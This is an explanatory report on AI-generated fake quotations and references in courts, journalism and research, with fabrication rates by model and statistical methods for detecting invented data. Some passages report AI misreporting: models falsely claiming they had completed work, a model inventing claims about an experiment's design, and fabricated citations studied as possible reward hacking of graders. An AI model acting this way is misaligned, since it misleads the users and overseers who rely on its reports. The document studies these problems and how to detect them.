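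According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations.

Judges and opposing lawyers find many invented quotations by looking up the cited cases. In a 2025 case, An v. Archblock, one party cited an earlier decision for the sentence "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery." The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) found that the decision was about an arrest warrant and did not contain the sentence. The judge then searched other cases and did not find it there either. The search covered the federal and state cases in the commercial database Westlaw, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Robo-Counsel* (2025), so the sentence is unlikely to be a real quotation attributed to the wrong case.

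The opposing side responded sooner in another Delaware case. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* describes a brief filed on 22 January 2026 that contained fabricated quotations, which the defendants pointed out five days later. The plaintiffs then filed a corrected brief, but according to *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026), they had only removed the quotation marks, and the brief still described cases inaccurately. A text search cannot check a paraphrase, so someone has to read the case.

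### Journalism

Journalism has no comparable count. Tobitt's *AI in journalism* (2026), a running list for the trade publication Press Gazette, covers only some of the main cases.

The people quoted often provide the decisive evidence. Futurism's *Drawing Lines* reports that Ars Technica retracted an article after Scott Shambaugh, the engineer it quoted, said that the words were not his. Readers had also noticed problems. The article linked to Shambaugh's blog post, but Aftermath's *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI That* reports that the quotations did not appear there, so searching that page for the exact words would have exposed them before publication.

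A reader also questioned the Poilievre quotation the day after the article appeared, telling the reporter that a search of Poilievre's speeches from March had not found it. The Times took more than two weeks to correct the article.

In the Netherlands, the freelance journalist Menno van den Bos became suspicious of an article by Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper editor, about a project on the future of journalism. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) reports that Vandermeersch had quoted eight people who did not appear in the project. Euronews (2026) reports that the newspaper NRC found dozens of false quotations in 15 of his 53 articles, and that seven of the people quoted confirmed they had never made the statements.

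Vandermeersch said he had worked from AI summaries and should have presented the words as paraphrases. The CJR article, written by one of the eight, rejects this explanation because there were no original remarks to paraphrase. Its writer had searched for the supposed quotation and not found it. Google's AI search summary had pointed to someone else's speech, which quoted the writer on another subject.

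The Times investigation of *The Future of Truth* began when a reporter wanted a source for a quotation from an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Rosenbaum later counted 26 faulty quotations in the book. Five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes had not removed them.

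## What happens to detection as models improve

Newer models usually invent fewer references, but the rate still depends heavily on the request and on whether the model can search the web. Over the same years, invented references have become more common in print. Statistical tests need more data as fabrications get closer to genuine material.

### Invented references from 2023 to 2026

The early fabrication rates are out of date. *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues, 2023) examined 30 short medical papers written by ChatGPT-3.5 in April 2023. The model invented 47% of the 115 references and got details wrong in another 46%, leaving 7% correct. In Walters and Wilder's tests that year, GPT-4 invented 18% of its references, about a third of GPT-3.5's rate.

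The widest recent comparison of models without web search is *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, released between 2023 and May 2026, to supply it. The models invented 55% of the references overall, and the five models from 2026 invented 35%. Individual rates ranged from 10% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98% for the small Ministral 3B.

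Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate partly because it declined 52% of the requests. When it did answer, it invented 21% of the references. Among the models that almost always answered, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 13%.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, gave ten models the same requests for references in four fields, again without search. The results depend on how closely a reference had to match a database record:

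| Model | Invented, strict matching | Invented, looser matching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The looser figures are probably closer to the truth. Naser had a model with web search look up 75 references that passed only the looser test, and it found that 71 were real. On either measure, the newer OpenAI model did better than its predecessor and the newer Anthropic model did slightly worse.

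Fabrication also depends on whether the user asks for citations. None of Naser's models produced formal references unless asked. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to open models at different stages of training. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in models that had been trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The effect was 48 percentage points larger than in models with only initial training. A simple grader that assessed the citations' surface features, without checking whether the works existed, rated the later-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. Naboulsi does not conclude that such grading causes fabrication, since following instructions alone might produce the same behavior.

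Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in 36 documents generated by systems including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1. Stricter demands for citations were associated with more invalid references, while freer prompts more often led to unsupported claims.

Web search does a great deal to prevent fabricated references, but early search tools still made up links, as Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* reported in March 2025. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten models and research agents, most of them now old. Between 3% and 13% of the web addresses these systems cited led to no page and had no archived copy.

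In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and first authors of 931 real papers and asked for complete references. With search, the models invented 1.8% of the details, but only 51% of the references were entirely correct. The models got 93% of the details right for famous papers and 65% for papers from 2025 and 2026. When they revised their answers using records from bibliographic databases, the share of fully correct references rose to 78%.

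The newest test of tools with search found almost no fabricated references. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked five tools, running on models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, for articles that mention a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. The tools named 120 articles, counting repeats. All of them exist, although some had the wrong title. The sample is small, and a tool that invents 2% of its references would still name 120 real ones in a row about 9% of the time. Another tool, NotebookLM, named a nonexistent article and gave it a DOI that belongs to an unrelated paper. Al Kalbani and colleagues had excluded its search because it used their published list of answers.

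Three tools were also asked to copy one quotation from each of 102 supplied articles. Every quotation from Codex and Claude Code was exact, but NotebookLM altered seven of its 101. In a separate summary, NotebookLM credited an article with a sentence that a referee had written about it.

Hallucination rates are much higher on some tasks that involve more than references. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 30% of cases with search and 60% without it, on a benchmark of three-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming.

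OpenAI's measurements concern problems related to fabricated references. A chart it published for its GPT-5 generation covers factual errors with web browsing on, not invented references. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra falsely claimed to have completed work much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why invented references in print can still rise

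The number of invented references that reach print is a product of three quantities:

invented references in print = references that models supply × share invented × share that nobody catches

The number of fabricated references in print can rise even as models fabricate a smaller share of the references they supply. Suppose models supply one million references in a year and fabricate 20% of them. If authors and editors miss 10% of the fabrications, 20,000 reach print. If models later supply ten million a year and fabricate only 4%, but authors and editors miss 20% of the fabrications, 80,000 reach print.

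Greater use of language models explains part of the real rise that the *Lancet* audit and other counts found. Zhao and colleagues note that the steepest increase began about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and suggest that tools that automatically find and insert citations may have contributed. They also found that the people most likely to cite nonexistent works now write more. From the years before 2023 to 2025, last authors on papers with such citations roughly doubled their output on arXiv and tripled it on SSRN, relative to comparable authors.

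There is less evidence on how often people check references. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% of 97 researchers copied reference entries without checking them, according to Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University. No one seems to have measured whether people check less than they used to. A decline would be understandable, since someone who finds 30 good references in a row from a model is more likely to stop checking than someone who finds that half are false.

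Checking also changes which fabrications survive. In this made-up example, a model produces 1,000 invented references, most of them crude:

| Type | Produced | Share caught | Left in print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 900 | 95% | 45 |
| Hard to notice | 100 | 20% | 80 |

Hard-to-notice references make up 10% of those the model produced but 64% of those that reach print. A verifier tested on fresh model output may therefore do worse on published papers.

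As models improve, a larger share of their errors may also be hard to notice. When the models tested by Topaz and colleagues named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the author list only 52%. Typically the first author was right and the model had invented the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 identified real papers about equally often, but Sonnet got the authors right in 29% of them and Opus in 79%. Searching by title would find a real paper for every one of these references, so it would miss the wrong authors.

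Restricting a model to approved sources can also shift the problem from invented references to uncited text. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a writing system that can cite only supplied literature, and none of the 168 citations it produced under this rule was invented. However, GPT-4o-mini wrote confidently about all 60 subtopics included in the test as traps, and it cited nothing in those passages that a reference checker could look up.

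Something similar happened with a much newer model. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a September 2026 session in which Claude Fable 5 reported accurate tables but made up three claims about how the experiment was designed. The researcher noticed inconsistencies and checked the source documents, since tracing the numbers in the tables would not have revealed the false claims.

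As fabrication becomes rarer, a larger share of a test's flags will be false alarms. About 21% of the flags from HALLMARK's two-stage cascade would be correct if 1% of references were invented, but only about 3% would be correct if that rate fell to 0.1% and the cascade's error rates stayed the same.

### How many records a test needs

A test can catch fabricated material only if that material differs from genuine material in the quantity tested. Digit counts, for instance, reveal little when the fabricated numbers come from a random number generator. Tests that rely on patterns in one model's output may fail on the next model's. TAB-AUDIT's detection rate fell from 93% on GPT-4o's tables to 22% on GPT-5.2's.

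Naser also trained a classifier to recognise invented references from their text alone. The invented references tended to list fewer authors, and 5% of them used "et al.", compared with 22% of real ones. On models left out of the training, the AUROC ranged from 0.67 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.92 for GPT-4o-mini. Invented references from newer models were harder to detect on average, although the AUROC for GPT-5-mini was 0.89. These scores are hard to interpret because the classifier was trained on the strict labels, under which many real references counted as invented.

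Statisticians measure how far one distribution is from another with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a value x has probability f(x) in fabricated data and g(x) in genuine data, the divergence of the fabricated data from the genuine data is

D = Σ f(x) ln( f(x) / g(x) )

D is zero when the two distributions are identical. By a standard result known as Stein's lemma, if an examiner has n independent records and keeps the detection rate fixed, the false positive rate of the best possible test falls roughly as

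false positive rate ≈ e^(−nD)

For one false alarm in 1,000, n has to be about ln(1,000)/D, or 6.9/D. Take heights with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and suppose the fabricated ones have the right spread but the wrong average:

| Error in average height | D | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 cm | 0.05 | about 140 |
| 0.45 cm | 0.001 | about 6,900 |

Because D depends on the square of the error here, the examiner needs a hundred times as many records when the error is ten times smaller.

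The formula is only a guide for small samples. In the first row, an exact calculation gives about 95 records for a 50% detection rate and 190 for 90%. The formula also assumes that the examiner knows both distributions, so a real test will usually need more records. Records that depend on each other, such as repeated measurements of one patient, carry less information than the same number of independent ones.

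The median file that Carlisle examined at *Anaesthesia* had 89 rows, and an examiner can't ask for more patients once a trial is over. A file that size is enough to detect a fairly large error in one column, but if D is 0.001, a test of 89 records would be barely better than guessing.

### Testing people who know the tests

When forgers know which test examiners use, examiners can test something else. Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues (2026; first circulated in 2025 as *Robust inference under Benford's law*) studied traders who know that customs officers use Benford's law. They assumed that these traders make the first digits of their declared values follow the law but invent the remaining digits.

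Their tests look at what follows the first digit. If 3,427 is written as 3.427, the first digit is 3 and the remaining fraction is 0.427. In data that follow Benford's law, the share of fractions up to u is

F(u) = Σ log₁₀(1 + u/d), summed over d = 1 to 9

For example, 54.7% of the fractions should be below 0.5, but only 50% will be if the trader spreads the later digits evenly. One of the new tests measures the largest gap between the distribution of the fractions and this formula, as in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Another subtracts the usual first-digit chi-square statistic from a statistic that uses all the digits, which leaves mostly information about the later digits. A combined test uses the smaller of the two p-values and corrects for running two tests.

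Barabesi and colleagues simulated manipulated data sets of 500 values and set the false positive rate to 1%. When the invented values came from an even distribution, the first-digit test flagged about 1% of the manipulated sets, no more than it would flag among genuine sets, while the combined test flagged about 56%. With other distributions, the combined test's detection rate ranged from 8% to almost 100%.

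Barabesi and colleagues then applied the tests to data from two real traders. The first trader had 290 distinct values, whose first digits fit Benford's law well (p ≈ 0.6), but the new tests all gave p-values below 0.01. The second had 2,298 values, whose first digits also fit, but the combined test gave a p-value of 0.004. This trader dealt in few kinds of goods, so Benford's law might not apply even if its declarations were honest. They treat both results as reasons for further checks, not as proof of fraud.

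Rounding can cause false alarms. If every value has only two significant digits, the test of the fractions rejects all genuine data sets. Barabesi and colleagues therefore calculate p-values from simulated data rounded to the same degree as the trader's data.

### Relationships that a forger may miss

One reply to the argument about sample size is that real data contain more relationships than a forger can reproduce. Even under Benford's law, the first digit and the fraction that follows it have a small correlation of 0.056. A forger who chooses them separately loses that correlation, even if each has the right distribution. Detecting the loss would take a few thousand values, but a patient record has many stronger relationships.

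The mathematics partly supports this reply. Testing several columns together never lowers D, so a forgery may look right in every column and still be easy to detect from the combinations. Testing many combinations also requires fewer extra records than one might expect. The median file at *Anaesthesia* had 49 columns, which form 1,176 pairs. To keep the risk of any false alarm to about one in 1,000 files, the examiner must use a threshold 1,176 times stricter for each pair. For a pair with a D of 0.05, this only doubles the number of records needed, from 140 to 280.

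The examiner needs genuine records to know what each relationship should look like, as in the case of the invented hip-fracture patients. A forger with genuine records can copy the relationships without understanding them by using a statistical model, such as the Gaussian copula fitted to the Lithuanian survey. In the 2025 follow-up by Taloni and colleagues, detailed instructions alone removed most of the warning signs from invented trials.

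The reply is therefore strongest when the forger has no genuine records and the examiner has many. It is much weaker for a small trial of a new treatment, where nobody yet knows which relationships to expect. Examiners could keep some of their tests secret so that forgers cannot prepare for them, but outsiders could not then measure the false positive rate, and an accused researcher would struggle to challenge the result.

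### Evidence from outside the data

No hospital treated the patients in invented records, however realistic those records become. Outside records can therefore expose a forgery even when its numbers look exactly like real ones, but each kind of outside record has its own weaknesses.

A registration shows what researchers planned before they had results. Naboulsi registered the study of fake citations in advance and published a hash of the question set, which is a short code calculated from the file. If anyone edits the file, its hash changes. Naboulsi later replaced 45 court opinions that were too recent for the test, but kept the original file so that others could compare the two. A hash cannot show that a file's contents were true. Someone could also register several plans and mention only the one that fitted the results, or register a trial and never run it.

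Instrument logs record when a machine ran, its settings, and often its errors and calibrations. An invented experiment may have no matching entry, or may require the machine to have been in two places at once. But many logs are ordinary text files, which a model can write as easily as data. Clocks can be wrong, and laboratories delete old files. Even a genuine log may show only that the machine measured something, not that the sample came from the patient named in the paper.

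Digital signatures make records harder to alter without detection. The instrument or hospital system uses a secret key to calculate a signature for each record, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes a value later, the check fails. But someone who steals the secret key can sign invented records, and an instrument will sign a correct measurement of the wrong sample.

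Database entries are the easiest of these records to check, but databases have gaps. Rao and colleagues counted a dead web address as invented if the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, had no copy, so a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented. In their later tests, paywalls and blocks on automated visitors left another 10–20% of addresses undecided. When they opened a sample of 600 in an ordinary browser, 89% led to a live page or one that blocked automated visits.

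Models can check the URLs they cite while they write. With a tool that looked up each URL, GPT-5.1 reduced the share of its cited URLs that were confirmed broken from 16.0% to 0.6%. The smaller GPT-5-nano ran the same check but kept proposing URLs that had already failed it. The page at a working URL may still not support the claim.

Fabricated references can also end up in databases, as Google Scholar has indexed some from published papers. Blocking known fakes would help little against new ones. The test by Topaz and colleagues included 50 passages that had contained an invented reference when published. The models almost never repeated that reference, and when they fabricated one, it was usually different.
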